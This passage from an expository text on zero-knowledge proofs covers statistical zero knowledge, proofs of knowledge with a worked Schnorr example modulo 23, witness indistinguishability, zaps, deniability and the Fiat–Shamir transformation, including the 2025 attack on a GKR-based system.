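A short witness shows that two graphs are isomorphic, but nobody knows a short witness for the claim that they aren't. Most complexity theorists expect NP to contain many claims whose negations have no short witnesses. By contrast, Tatsuaki Okamoto proved in 1996 that SZK is closed under complement, meaning that whenever a kind of claim is in SZK, so is its negation.

This is easiest to see from another complete problem, which Goldreich and Vadhan found later. Given two programs, the problem is to decide whether the first one's output has noticeably more entropy than the second's or noticeably less. Entropy is the average amount of randomness in a program's output, measured in bits, so a uniform choice among $N$ strings has entropy $\log_2 N$. Swapping the programs reverses the answer, so both answers are equally easy to prove.

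To turn a question about distance into one about entropy, let $b$ be a fair coin toss and $Y$ a sample from $C_b$. Program $A$ outputs both $b$ and $Y$. Program $B$ outputs $Y$ and the result of an unrelated coin that lands heads 11 per cent of the time, which adds half a bit of entropy. If $C_0$ and $C_1$ are far apart, $Y$ determines $b$, so $A$ has half a bit less entropy than $B$. If they are alike, $b$ adds one bit, so $A$ has half a bit more.

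For example, suppose the programs output random renamings of the four-vertex path and the four-vertex star, which have 12 and 4 different copies. Then $Y$ and $A$ each have 3.79 bits of entropy, and $B$ has 4.29. If both graphs are paths instead, $Y$ has 3.58 bits, $A$ has 4.58 and $B$ has 4.08, so $A$ now has more entropy than $B$.

Okamoto also showed that every claim in SZK has a proof in which the verifier sends only its coin tosses and keeps none secret, provided that the verifier follows the rules. This is surprising because the protocol for far-apart programs would prove nothing if the prover could see the verifier's coin. Goldwasser and Sipser's older conversion also makes the coins public, but it may not preserve zero knowledge.

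### From honest verifiers to all verifiers

The far-apart protocol is safe only with an honest verifier, because a dishonest one can use the trick with 42. Goldreich, Sahai and Vadhan proved in *Honest-Verifier Statistical Zero-Knowledge Equals General Statistical Zero-Knowledge* that every claim with a statistical zero-knowledge proof against the honest verifier also has one against all verifiers. The theorem doesn't make the original protocol safe, but it provides a new protocol for the same claim.

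They start from Okamoto's version, in which the verifier only sends random strings. A dishonest verifier can then gain an advantage only by sending strings that aren't random, so the prover and verifier choose each string together. In an earlier method of this kind, a dishonest verifier could still confine the outcome to a fraction of all strings, say one in 16. The simulator had to produce a whole conversation with an honest verifier, and it succeeded only if each of the verifier's strings fell within that fraction. For three rounds this happens once in 4,096 tries, but for 100 rounds it practically never does.

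In the new method, the two parties jointly choose a set of $2^n$ strings, and the prover picks one at random from the set. The simulator can start with the string it wants and only has to produce a random set that contains it. Goldreich, Sahai and Vadhan showed that this is possible for all but an exponentially small fraction of strings. But a cheating prover can choose the most favourable string in each set, which may multiply its chance of success by $2^n$ in every round. To compensate, the method first repeats the original proof until its error is far smaller. With $n=100$ and 10 rounds, the prover's chance of success grows by a factor of at most $2^{1000}$, so an initial error of $2^{-1100}$ rises to at most $2^{-100}$.

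Earlier versions of the theorem assumed that one-way functions exist or that a particular problem is hard, in order to restrain the verifier. The new version needs no assumption. It also covers verifiers with unlimited computing power, which the usual definition does not. This is possible because the simulator can query the verifier's strategy without computing it. The new protocol has twice as many rounds, and the parties have to repeat it to make the chance of a false acceptance negligible.

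The theorem assumes a non-quantum verifier. Watrous (2005), in *Zero-knowledge against quantum attacks*, proved a counterpart for quantum proofs. Every problem with a quantum proof that is statistically zero-knowledge against the honest verifier also has one that is zero-knowledge against all efficient quantum verifiers.

These general constructions may need a very powerful prover. In the far-apart protocol, for instance, the prover must recognise where a sample came from, and a short witness may not help. For the lattice problems, *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers* gives protocols that an ordinary computer can run given a suitable witness, such as a lattice point close to the target.

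### Why NP-complete claims are probably excluded

The far-apart protocol has only two messages. Because SZK is closed under complement, the claim that two programs are nearly alike has an equally short proof, so SZK lies in both AM and co-AM. AM is the class of claims that have proofs with a fixed number of messages in which the verifier sends only its coin tosses, and co-AM is the class of claims whose negations have such proofs. These proofs don't have to keep anything secret. Fortnow, Aiello and Håstad proved these bounds in the 1980s, before anyone knew of a complete problem.

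The polynomial hierarchy would collapse if an NP-complete claim had a proof with a logarithmic statistical leak. It would also collapse if such a claim were in SZK, because the claim's negation would then have a proof with a fixed number of messages. So three-colourability, which is NP-complete, is probably not in SZK. Problems in SZK, such as graph isomorphism, quadratic residuosity and the approximate lattice problem, are probably not NP-complete. Most problems that cryptographers commonly study have statistical zero-knowledge proofs, so much of cryptography seems to depend on hard problems that are not among the hardest in NP.

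A prover can still get lasting secrecy for an NP-complete claim by using an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. The prover can use commitments that hide their contents from observers with any amount of computing power but bind only a prover with limited power. Such commitments exist if one-way functions do. A cheating prover would have to break them during the session, whereas someone trying to read an ordinary commitment has unlimited time. An argument is therefore often the better choice for a secret that must last for decades.

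The problem may lie outside SZK for distances such as 0.6 and 0.4, where nobody knows how to polarise. Berman and colleagues showed that it is still in both AM and co-AM as long as the gap is noticeable. They also showed that if the problem is hard on typical inputs, one-way functions exist. The candidate function takes $b$ and a random string $x$ and outputs $C_b(x)$. Someone who could find random inputs that lead to a given output could do so many times and see how often $b$ was 1. Averaging this over many outputs would give a good estimate of the distance.

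### Many claims at once

Proving separately that each of a million public keys is properly formed takes a million times as much communication as proving it for one. Mu, Nassar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Strong Batching for Non-Interactive Statistical Zero-Knowledge* how to prove many claims together with much less communication, provided the claims are in NISZK. This is the part of SZK in which the prover needs to send only one message, given a random string that both parties can see. Nobody knows whether NISZK includes all of SZK.

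Their simplest example concerns programs that turn 100-bit strings into 100-bit strings. The prover claims that a program is a permutation, meaning that every string is the output of exactly one input. The alternative is that every output comes from two inputs, so the program never produces half of all strings. Given the shared random string $r$, the prover sends an $x$ that the program turns into $r$. If the claim is false, there is a 1/2 probability that no such $x$ exists. A simulator can pick $x$ first and let $r$ be the program's output.

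For a million programs, the prover feeds the output of each into the next and sends one $x$ that the whole chain turns into $r$. One faulty program anywhere in the chain halves the number of possible outputs, so the verifier again detects it with probability at least 1/2. With 30 random strings, the prover sends 3,000 bits and the chance of missing a fault is below one in a billion, no matter how many programs there are.

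Claims in NISZK generally translate into a harder problem, in which the programs' outputs are longer than their inputs. Either almost every input has its own output, or almost every output comes from at least $L$ inputs. To link such programs, Mu and colleagues shorten each output with a random hash function, which makes some strings collide. If there are $N$ possible inputs, the first hash function leaves only about 63 per cent of the $N$ short strings in use. If every link lost the same share, a long chain would have almost no outputs left.

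But the strings collide less often as they become sparser. After $k$ links, the number of possible outputs is still roughly $N/k$ if all the programs are good, whereas one bad program reduces it to about $N/L$, and $L$ can be far larger than $k$. Deciding whether a program has many possible outputs is NP-hard in general, so Mu and colleagues instead use the chance that two independent runs of the chain give the same output. When the programs themselves have no accidental collisions, this chance starts at $1/N$ and rises by at most $1/N$ per link on average. The chain's output therefore keeps enough entropy for an existing NISZK protocol to recognise it.

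Sending a million hash functions would cancel the reduction in communication, so the method generates all of them from a short random string. The total communication for $k$ claims then grows only as a power of $\log k$, although the verifier still needs time to read all the claims. In earlier protocols, both the communication and the number of rounds grew in proportion to $k$. These include the protocol in *Public-Coin Statistical Zero-Knowledge Batch Verification against Malicious Verifiers* by Kaslasi, Rothblum and Vasudevan (2021), which is secure against dishonest verifiers.

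In all these problems, the verifier has the programs. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) extends statistical and perfect zero knowledge to a verifier who can only draw samples from an unknown source, such as a lottery machine. Existing protocols here reveal a lot about the source. The new protocols include a statistical zero-knowledge proof that a source is not uniform, which would let a prover show that the lottery is unfair without revealing which numbers are more likely to come up.

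## What does a proof show, and hide, about the prover's secret?

A verifier may want to know that a witness exists, or that this particular prover has one. Someone can be certain that a witness exists without having it. If $N$ is an odd prime, $2^{N-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $N$. Since $2^{14}$ leaves remainder 4 on division by 15, we know that 15 is composite without having found its factors, 3 and 5. For a 600-digit number, a computer can do the same calculation almost instantly but may be unable to find the factors.

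When a user logs in to a server, she only has to show that she has her account's password, because everyone already knows that the account has one. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, Feige, Fiat and Shamir based identification on proofs of knowledge, in which the prover shows that it has a secret. They describe ordinary zero-knowledge proofs as revealing one bit, the truth of the claim, and proofs of knowledge as revealing none. Similarly, the server learns from the login only that it is talking to the right person.

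### Getting the secret out of the prover

Cryptographers say that a program knows a witness if someone who has the program could compute the witness from it with reasonable effort. Searching the program's memory isn't enough, because the witness might be encrypted or scattered in pieces. Instead, a second program, called the extractor, runs the prover, sends it challenges, then rewinds it and sends different ones.

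Bellare and Goldreich, in *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, state the definition as follows. Let $p$ be the probability that some prover convinces the verifier of a claim of length $n$, and let $\kappa$ be the knowledge error, the chance of success that the protocol allows to a prover who knows nothing. The protocol is a proof of knowledge if a single extractor works for every prover with $p > \kappa$ and finds a witness in an average of at most

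$$\frac{q(n)}{p-\kappa}$$

steps, where $q$ is a fixed polynomial. If $\kappa$ is 0, a prover who succeeds once in 1,000 sessions may take the extractor 1,000 times as long as one who always succeeds. A false claim has no witness for the extractor to find, so no prover can convince the verifier of it with probability above $\kappa$. A proof of knowledge with a small knowledge error is therefore also sound.

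Suppose a prover tosses a coin at the start. On heads it always convinces the verifier, and on tails it does so with probability $2^{-100}$. The prover succeeds in just over half of all sessions, so the extractor should be fast on average. But if the extractor keeps working with a prover that tossed tails, it needs about $2^{100}$ steps, which makes its average running time far too long. Bellare and Goldreich's extractor gives up after a time limit and starts again with new coin tosses. The right limit depends on the prover, so the extractor tries many limits in parallel.

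In the isomorphism protocol, an extractor needs only two answers about the same graph $H$, which together give the secret renaming. Two answers are also enough in Blum's protocol, where opening all the boxes shows which vertex each position stands for, and the loop through the positions then gives the tour. In the colouring protocol, the extractor has to ask about every edge in turn. The knowledge error of a single round is $1-1/E$, the chance that a prover with one badly coloured edge among $E$ passes.

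The verifier can't pull the witness out of a successful prover as the extractor does, because the verifier gets only one answer for each first message, while the extractor can rewind the prover and get a second answer for the same message. The simulator can rewind the verifier in the same way. Nobody needs to run the extractor in practice, since its existence is enough to show that a successful prover must have the witness in some form.

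Secrecy depends on the verifier being unable to rewind the prover. A thief might be able to rewind a smart card by cutting its power and making it start again with the same random numbers. Cryptographers have designed zero-knowledge proofs that survive such resets, but Dwork and Naor, in *Zaps and Their Applications*, note that these cannot be proofs of knowledge, because a verifier that can reset the prover can do whatever the extractor does.

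### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

Claus Schnorr's protocol proves that the prover knows a secret exponent. In this example, we calculate modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. Because there are eleven of them, 2 has order 11, and we can reduce exponents modulo 11. The prover's secret is 7, and the public value is 13, the remainder when $2^7 = 128$ is divided by 23.

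With numbers this small, anyone can find the exponent from the list. Finding it is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it when the modulus has many hundreds of digits. Every number in the list is a power of 2, so 13 certainly has an exponent, and a proof is useful only for showing that the prover knows it.

1. The prover picks a random exponent $r$, say 5, and sends $2^5 = 32$, or 9 modulo 23.
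2. The verifier sends a random challenge $c$ between 0 and 10.
3. The prover sends the answer $s = r + 7c$ modulo 11.

The verifier checks that $2^s$ equals $9 \cdot 13^c$ modulo 23. If the challenge $c$ is 3, the prover computes $5 + 21 = 26$, reduces it modulo 11, and sends $s = 4$. Both sides then equal 16. If $c$ is 8, the prover computes $5 + 56 = 61$ and sends $s = 6$, and both sides equal 18.

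To get both answers, the extractor lets the prover send 9, sends the challenge 3, and receives 4. It then rewinds the prover to just after the 9, sends 8, and receives 6. If $w$ is the secret, then $r + 3w = 4$ and $r + 8w = 6$ modulo 11. Subtracting removes $r$ and leaves $5w = 2$. Since $5 \cdot 9 = 45$ leaves remainder 1, dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 9, so $w = 2 \cdot 9 = 18$, which is 7 modulo 11. A prover who used the same $r$ in two sessions would give an ordinary verifier these two equations.

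Someone who doesn't know the exponent can still pass by guessing the challenge. A cheat who expects 3 can choose the answer 4 first and then find a first message that fits. The message must give $2^4 = 16$ when multiplied by $13^3$, which is 12 modulo 23, so it must be 9. The resulting record, 9, 3, 4, is the same as the honest prover's. But the cheat can't answer any other challenge, so the probability of success is 1/11. In real use the order is far larger, so a guess has practically no chance.

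The same trick lets a simulator imitate an honest verifier's view. Against a dishonest verifier, the simulator has to guess and rewind, as in the isomorphism protocol. That takes about 11 tries here but too many to be feasible with realistic parameters, so this simulator doesn't show that the full-sized protocol is zero-knowledge against every verifier.

### Which witness did the prover use?

Feige and Shamir, in *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols* (1990), proposed a weaker kind of secrecy that needs no simulator. Suppose a claim $x$ has several witnesses, such as different Hamiltonian tours of one graph. A protocol is witness indistinguishable if no efficient verifier can tell which one the prover is using. For any two witnesses $w_1$ and $w_2$ and any auxiliary input $H$,

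$$\mathrm{View}_{V^*}(x,w_1,H)\approx \mathrm{View}_{V^*}(x,w_2,H).$$

Since $H$ can be anything, the verifier may even know both witnesses already.

Every zero-knowledge protocol with an efficient prover is witness indistinguishable. The simulator is not given a witness, so its output does not depend on which one the prover uses. The verifier's view with either witness must be indistinguishable from that output, so the verifier cannot tell which witness the prover used.

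When there is only one witness, however, every protocol meets the condition, because the two sides of the formula are identical. Even a prover who sends the exponent 7 to the verifier meets it.

Unlike zero knowledge, witness indistinguishability still holds when sessions are combined in any way, including in parallel. Suppose 50 sessions overlap, and we change the prover's witness in one session at a time, like the contents of the closed boxes in the colouring protocol. A verifier that could detect the total change could detect at least one of these steps. It could then distinguish the witnesses in that session alone by simulating the other 49 itself, with their witnesses supplied in $H$. This would contradict witness indistinguishability for a single session. The provers must be efficient for the verifier to simulate them, but the argument needs no rewinding. The prover and verifier can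 therefore run all the rounds of Blum's protocol at once, in three messages, and keep witness indistinguishability.

Feige and Shamir constructed a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge of a discrete logarithm in which the prover sends the logarithm to any verifier that first proves it already knows it. The verifier learns nothing new in a single session, but a dishonest verifier running two sessions in parallel can pass off one prover's proof as its own and get the logarithm from the other prover.

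### Two secrets, one of them enough

We can give Schnorr's protocol two possible witnesses by using two public values, 13 and 3, and having the prover show that it knows the exponent of at least one. A prover that knows the exponent of 13, which is 7, but not the exponent of 3 can answer honestly for 13 and cheat for 3.

For the value 3, the prover chooses the challenge 2 and the answer 9 in advance. The first message must then be 16, because $2^9$ and $16 \cdot 3^2$ both leave remainder 6. For the value 13, the prover picks $r = 5$ and sends 9 as before. The verifier replies with a single challenge, say 10, which the prover must split into two challenges that add up to 10 modulo 11. It already used 2 for the value 3, so the challenge for 13 is 8, and the honest answer is 6.

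The exponent of 3 is 8, since $2^8 = 256$ leaves remainder 3. A prover who knew the 8 but not the 7 could have produced the same record. It would have chosen the challenge 8 and the answer 6 for the value 13 in advance, which forces the first message 9. For the value 3 it would have picked $r = 4$, sent $2^4 = 16$, and answered the challenge 2 with $4 + 2 \cdot 8 = 20$, or 9 modulo 11. Every record is equally likely with either secret, so the verifier couldn't tell which one the prover has, even with unlimited computing power. A prover who knows neither exponent must choose both challenges in advance, and the chance that they add up to the verifier's challenge is only 1 in 11.

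This also protects the secret itself. If a verifier could often learn one of the two exponents from a session, we could use it to compute discrete logarithms. Given a public value whose exponent we want, we make a second value with an exponent we choose, present the two in random order, and play the prover with the exponent we know. The verifier can't tell which exponent that is, so at least half of its successes give us the one we want. If discrete logarithms are hard to compute, no such verifier exists.

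Feige and Shamir call a protocol witness hiding if taking part in it doesn't enable the verifier to produce a complete witness it couldn't produce before. The definition concerns randomly generated claims, so the protocol may reveal the witness for a few claims that almost never come up. Their theorem extends the argument about two exponents to any problem whose instances someone can generate together with a witness. A witness-indistinguishable proof of knowledge is also witness hiding when the prover uses it to show that it can solve at least one of two independently generated instances.

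A single instance is enough if its witnesses are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help to find another. Square roots modulo a large number are an example. Suppose we square a number, act as the prover with that number as our root, and the verifier learns a root from the proof. Half the time, the verifier's root and ours together reveal the factors of the modulus, as 7 and 2 did for 15. So if nobody can factor the modulus, the verifier can't learn a root from the proof.

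A witness-indistinguishable proof can reveal the secret even when there are several witnesses, if those witnesses aren't independent. For example, some graphs have only one three-colouring apart from renaming the colours, which gives six witnesses. If the prover shuffles the colours at random and sends the entire colouring, the proof is witness indistinguishable because the verifier can't tell which of the six the prover started with. But the verifier now has one colouring and can get the other five by renaming the colours.

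A secret that is the only witness for its claim can still be safe, but witness indistinguishability alone doesn't guarantee this. Bellare and Palacio proved Schnorr's protocol secure for identification, even against dishonest verifiers running many sessions, but they needed a stronger assumption than the hardness of discrete logarithms. Roughly, they assumed that an attacker who can have any $n$ discrete logarithms computed on request still cannot find $n+1$ of them. In *On the Security of Classic Protocols for Unique Witness Relations*, Deng, Song and colleagues (2017) showed that a relaxed version of such an assumption is enough for witness hiding when the protocol runs on its own. They also showed that Blum's protocol and others like it hide even a unique witness if the claims are generated under certain conditions. Using a second public value avoids the problem but roughly doubles the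 work.

### Either the claim is true or I know this trapdoor

In both Barak's protocol and proofs with a shared random string, the simulator can prove an alternative to the claim because it has a secret, called a trapdoor, that a real prover lacks. The trapdoor is the verifier's code in Barak's protocol and a planted seed in proofs with a shared string.

In a third method, the verifier makes the trapdoor. The verifier chooses two exponents, sends the two corresponding public values, and proves, in the way just described, that it knows at least one of the exponents. The prover then gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that either the claim is true or the prover knows one of these exponents.

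To cheat, a prover would need one of the exponents, but the verifier's proof is witness hiding, so it doesn't help the prover find one. The simulator can rewind the verifier during that proof, extract an exponent, and use it for the rest of the session.

The prover's proof has to be a proof of knowledge. Both public values certainly have exponents, so the statement "the claim is true or an exponent exists" is always true, and proving it would not show that the claim is true. With a planted seed, the second alternative is almost always false for a truly random string, so ordinary soundness is enough. A prover with unlimited computing power could compute the exponents, so the method gives only an argument.

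Feige and Shamir's short zero-knowledge arguments follow this plan with a different trapdoor, which lets its owner open a commitment as either 0 or 1. They take five messages if one-way functions exist, and four if some one-way function never maps two inputs to the same output. The verifier's own proof only needs to be witness hiding, which is easier to achieve in a few messages. Requiring it to be zero-knowledge would have been circular, because the method is supposed to produce a short zero-knowledge proof in the first place.

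### Zaps

Goldreich and Oren's theorem rules out two-message zero-knowledge proofs for hard claims. Their argument puts the simulator in the prover's place, so it doesn't apply to witness indistinguishability, which has no simulator. Dwork and Naor found two-message witness-indistinguishable proofs, which they called zaps, for all of NP. In a zap, the verifier sends random bits and the prover replies with a proof.

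The construction starts from one-message zero-knowledge proofs that use a shared random string, and it removes the need for anyone to guarantee that the string is random. A verifier who chose the string could pick one of the rare strings for which the proof reveals something about the witness. A prover who chose it could run the simulator and prove anything. Combining one string from each party doesn't help, because the prover moves second and can choose its string to produce any combination it likes.

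Dwork and Naor have the verifier send many strings $B_1, \dots, B_m$, while the prover picks only one random string $C$. The prover combines $C$ with each $B_j$ by XOR, bit by bit, and gives a separate proof for each of the $m$ results. The verifier accepts only if all the proofs are valid.

A cheating prover can choose $C$ to make one of the combined strings favourable, but it can't do this for all of them. Suppose each string has 1,000 bits, the claim also has 1,000 bits, and a random string allows a proof of a given false claim with probability at most $2^{-100}$. For a fixed $C$ and a fixed false claim, the chance that all of $m = 21$ strings allow a proof is at most $2^{-2100}$. There are at most $2^{1000}$ choices of $C$ and $2^{1000}$ false claims, so the chance that any combination of them works is at most

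$$2^{1000}\cdot 2^{1000}\cdot 2^{-2100} = 2^{-100}.$$

A dishonest verifier can't gain anything by its choice of strings. XORing any $B_j$ it sends with the random $C$ gives a random string, so each proof by itself is as safe as it would be with a properly shared string. We can then change the witness in one proof at a time, as with overlapping sessions. But the 21 results are not independent, since they all depend on the same $C$. A simulator that chose $C$ to control one of them couldn't control the other 20, so this argument doesn't prove zero knowledge.

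The calculation covers every false claim of the given length at once, so the verifier can publish its message once, and provers can use it for any number of claims, including claims they choose after seeing it. The calculation also implies that some fixed message would work for everyone, which would reduce the proof to a single message, but the counting argument doesn't provide a way to find that fixed message.

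Dwork and Naor's zaps exist if there are suitable trapdoor permutations, rearrangements of a set that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. In *ZAPs and Non-Interactive Witness Indistinguishability from Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2014), Bitansky and Paneth built zaps and one-message proofs from a method of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. They note that earlier one-message proofs relied either on zaps and an assumption from complexity theory or on a specific assumption from number theory.

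### What the verifier may still learn

Suppose every Hamiltonian tour of a large graph uses the edge between vertices 3 and 8, and no efficient program could have discovered this fact. A zero-knowledge proof that the graph has a tour can't help the verifier discover that fact either. If the protocol is also a proof of knowledge, the verifier learns that the prover has a tour as well as that one exists.

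Witness indistinguishability allows the prover to reveal that its tour uses a particular edge if every tour of the graph uses that edge. It protects only the differences between witnesses, so if the graph has a single tour, the prover may reveal all of it.

Witness hiding allows the prover to reveal which of two known tours it has, or ten edges of a secret one, as long as the verifier still can't find a complete tour. This is enough for a login, where an impostor needs the whole secret, but it would protect medical records poorly, because a single line may be sensitive. Feige and Shamir left open whether their witness-indistinguishable protocols also hide individual bits of the witness. Witness hiding can also fail when sessions run in parallel, so Feige and Shamir first prove that the combined sessions are witness indistinguishable and then deduce that the combined sessions hide the witness.

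Zero knowledge implies witness hiding, so zero knowledge is impossible wherever witness hiding is. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) found that both are impossible for some computations that consult an outside oracle.

The weaker guarantees can be an advantage. A digital signature can't be zero-knowledge, because anyone who could simulate signatures could forge them, but it can be witness hiding if it keeps the signing key secret. Feige and Shamir point out that the verifier may likewise be unable to produce the record of a witness-hiding proof alone, so the record may serve as evidence that the session took place.

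## Can a convinced verifier convince anyone else?

The record of a zero-knowledge proof normally can't convince anyone who wasn't there, because the verifier could have produced an equally good record alone by running the simulator. Cryptographers call such a proof deniable, because the prover can deny taking part and the record can't prove otherwise. The verifier can still tell other people what happened, but they have to trust the verifier.

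### Two videotapes

*How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson, explains this with a story about a cave. The entrance forks into two passages that both look like dead ends, but magic words open a wall between their far ends. Mick Ali knows the words and wants to convince a television reporter of this without revealing them. He goes down one of the passages alone. The reporter then walks to the fork with a camera, tosses a coin, and calls out the side on which Mick must come out. If Mick is on the other side, he uses the words to open the wall and cross over. They film forty scenes, and he comes out on the correct side every time. Someone who didn't know the words would do this with probability $1/2^{40}$, or about one in a trillion.

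A jealous reporter from another network hires an actor who looks like Mick but doesn't know the words. The actor is on the wrong side in about half the scenes. The reporter cuts those and keeps filming until he has 40 good ones, which takes about 80 scenes on average. When the two networks go to court, neither the judges nor the experts can tell the tapes apart. The first reporter is convinced because he tossed the coin himself after Mick went in, but a viewer can't tell from the tape that nobody edited it.

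The jealous reporter could also save film by agreeing beforehand with the actor on a list of forty choices. Quisquater and colleagues point out that this trick still works in an imaginary cave with a million million passages, where a single scene is as convincing as forty in the original. Filming there until the actor happened to guess right would take far too long, but if they agree on the passage first, the first take succeeds.

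A tape would be good evidence if it ruled out both tricks. One continuous shot of forty fair coin tosses would be enough, as long as nobody had tampered with the coin or the film. So a verifier who wants to convince other people needs challenges that those people can check afterwards, which a hash function can provide.

### Challenges that anyone can check

A hash function is a public program that turns any data into a short string that looks random. In the isomorphism protocol, a dishonest verifier can choose its request by hashing all the messages so far and using one bit of the result, instead of tossing a coin, and the prover won't notice. Anyone who later reads the record can recompute the hash and see that the two parties didn't agree on a list of requests beforehand.

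With one bit per round, the record is still worthless as evidence. A forger can guess the bit, prepare a graph $H$ to suit the guess, and compute the hash. If the bit comes out wrong, the forger tries another $H$. This takes two tries per round on average, or 80 for forty rounds.

Now suppose the prover sends all forty graphs at once, and the verifier takes forty bits from a single hash of all the graphs. Replacing one graph changes the whole hash, so a forger has to get all forty bits right at the same time. That takes about $2^{40}$ tries, or 1.1 trillion, which is a lot of work but possible. With 100 graphs, it takes about $10^{30}$ tries, which is infeasible. In general, forging a record with $k$ bits takes about $2^k$ tries, so for large $k$ the record is evidence that someone who knew the secret renaming took part.

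This verifier therefore gains something from the parallel protocol that it couldn't have produced alone. The same reasoning applies to any protocol in which the verifier sends only random bits. Suppose nobody can feasibly make a valid record with hashed challenges for a false claim. If the protocol were zero-knowledge, a simulator could make such records for true claims, so anyone could decide whether a claim is true by running the simulator and checking its record, as with one-message proofs. So if the claims are hard to decide, such a protocol can't be both zero-knowledge and sound with hashed challenges.

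### Signatures

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986 that the prover compute the challenges itself, using a hash function. It then doesn't need a verifier to send them, and can publish a proof that anyone can check at any time. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares this to a student who has to convince a whole auditorium that his homework is correct. The audience may suspect that he bribed the professor who picks which answers to inspect, so a hash of the locked answers determines the choice instead, and everyone can check that it was followed.

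The Fiat–Shamir method turns Schnorr's protocol into a digital signature. In the earlier example, the prover's secret is 7 and her public value is 13, the remainder of $2^7$ modulo 23. To sign the text "I owe Bob £20", she picks $r = 5$, computes $2^5 = 9$ modulo 23, and hashes the text together with 13 and 9. If the hash gives the challenge 3, her answer is 4, and the signature consists of 9 and 4. Anyone can recompute the challenge and check that $2^4$ and $9 \cdot 13^3$ both leave remainder 16. If Bob changes the amount to £2,000, the hash changes, say to 8, and the signature fails because $9 \cdot 13^8$ leaves remainder 18 rather than 16.

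A forger can still choose a challenge and an answer first, then compute the first message from them. But the hash of that message will give a different challenge about ten times in eleven, and almost always if the numbers are realistically large.

Challenges generated by a hash function have to be longer than those sent by a live verifier. With 20 challenge bits, a cheating prover has about one chance in a million of fooling a live verifier, and a failed attempt exposes the cheating. If the challenge comes from a hash function instead, the prover can make about a million attempts in private and publish only the one that works.

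### The attack of 2025

In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that Fiat–Shamir signatures are secure in the random oracle model. This model treats the hash function as a random function that everyone can query but nobody can look inside, whereas a real hash function is a short program that anyone can read and copy into other programs.

Barak's zero-knowledge protocol stops being sound if the verifier's random string $r$ is replaced by a hash of the prover's commitment. Its soundness relies on a cheating prover being unable to commit to a program that predicts $r$. The hash function is such a program, so a cheating prover can commit to its code and then prove anything. Using Barak's technique, Goldwasser and Yael Kalai showed in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003) that some secure three-message identification schemes become insecure signature schemes whatever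 hash function is used.

Researchers had designed these protocols to fail, so many programmers assumed that protocols in use were safe. Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov challenged this assumption in 2025 by attacking a proof system based on GKR, a protocol for showing that a program gives a certain output on some secret input. According to Quanta Magazine, the system first hashes the program so the prover can't switch programs later. It then uses further hashes to choose which steps of the computation to check.

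The attackers wrote a program that can work out in advance which steps the verifier will check. The program needs its own hash to do this, but it can't contain that hash, because adding it would change the program. The cheat therefore supplies the hash as part of the secret input. The program computes the challenges and arranges its internal steps so that the checked ones look right, and the verifier accepts an output that the program never produced. The attack works with every hash function. The malicious part can also be hidden in a useful program, such as one that grades homework. The altered program gives every student the correct grade, but a cheat can use it to "prove" that wrong answers got full marks.

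Polyhedra, a company that sold a version of the system, quickly released a patch that the attackers had suggested. A month later, Arnon and Yogev (2025) proposed another defence in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*. Both defences require the program being checked to be simpler than the hash function, so that the program can't contain the code for computing the challenges. Some applications may be unable to meet this condition, and Rothblum warned that other attacks may exist.

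Cryptographers disagreed about the danger. Eylon Yogev thought that someone could easily use the attack to steal money, since blockchains rely on such proofs to check computations done by outside computers. Ran Canetti pointed out that programmers often modify complicated code, so an attacker might slip the malicious part in unnoticed. Justin Thaler thought people were unlikely to choose such a program, because others would probably be more efficient. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) called the situation "still highly contrived" and expected no practical break, though he thought the result ruled out general proofs that the method is secure. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) describes the attacked protocols as natural. Both descriptions seem right, because people use the protocol, but nobody would write the program it has to check without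 meaning to cheat. The risk therefore depends mostly on who writes the program and how carefully others read it.

Thaler was more worried about ordinary programming mistakes, and some evidence supports this concern. In *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov found a real verifier that computed its last challenge incorrectly, which made the system vulnerable. Such mistakes can break even Schnorr signatures. If the hash covers the text but not the first message, a forger can compute the challenge 3, choose the answer 4, and work backwards to the first message 9 without knowing the secret. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a draft technical specification by Orrù (2026), describes a uniform procedure for computing the challenges, which should make such errors less likely.

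### Zero-knowledge but not deniable

A published Fiat–Shamir proof can count as zero-knowledge under the usual definition for the random oracle model, and a one-message proof that uses a shared random string can count as zero-knowledge under the usual definition for that setting. Yet anyone who receives either proof can forward it. Pass's *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model* (2003) traces this to the extra powers these definitions give the simulator.

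With a shared string, the simulator chooses the string and can plant a trapdoor in it. In the random oracle model, it chooses the hash function's outputs. To fake the signature above, it picks the challenge 3 and the answer 4, computes the first message 9, and sets the hash of the text, 13 and 9 to 3. A real verifier can't do this, because the string and the hash function were fixed before the session began. So the existence of a simulator no longer means that the verifier could have made the record.

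Pass calls a protocol deniable if the verifier itself could run the simulator. When a protocol uses a shared string, the simulator must therefore work with a string someone else has chosen, and the judge who compares the records sees that string too. Under this definition, the shared string loses most of its advantages. For example, one-message deniable proofs exist only for claims the verifier could have decided alone.

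Pass also showed that a deniable protocol with a shared string can't be much more efficient than one without. The prover and verifier can make the string themselves in three messages. The prover commits to a random string, the verifier sends another, and the prover opens the commitment. They XOR the two strings and use the result as the shared string. This turns any deniable protocol with a shared string into an ordinary zero-knowledge protocol with little overhead.

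The random oracle is more useful because the simulator needs to give up only its power to choose the hash function's outputs. It can still see the queries the verifier's program makes, which is fair because a verifier can always watch its own program. Pass used this approach to build deniable arguments for all of NP with only two messages, the fewest possible for hard claims.

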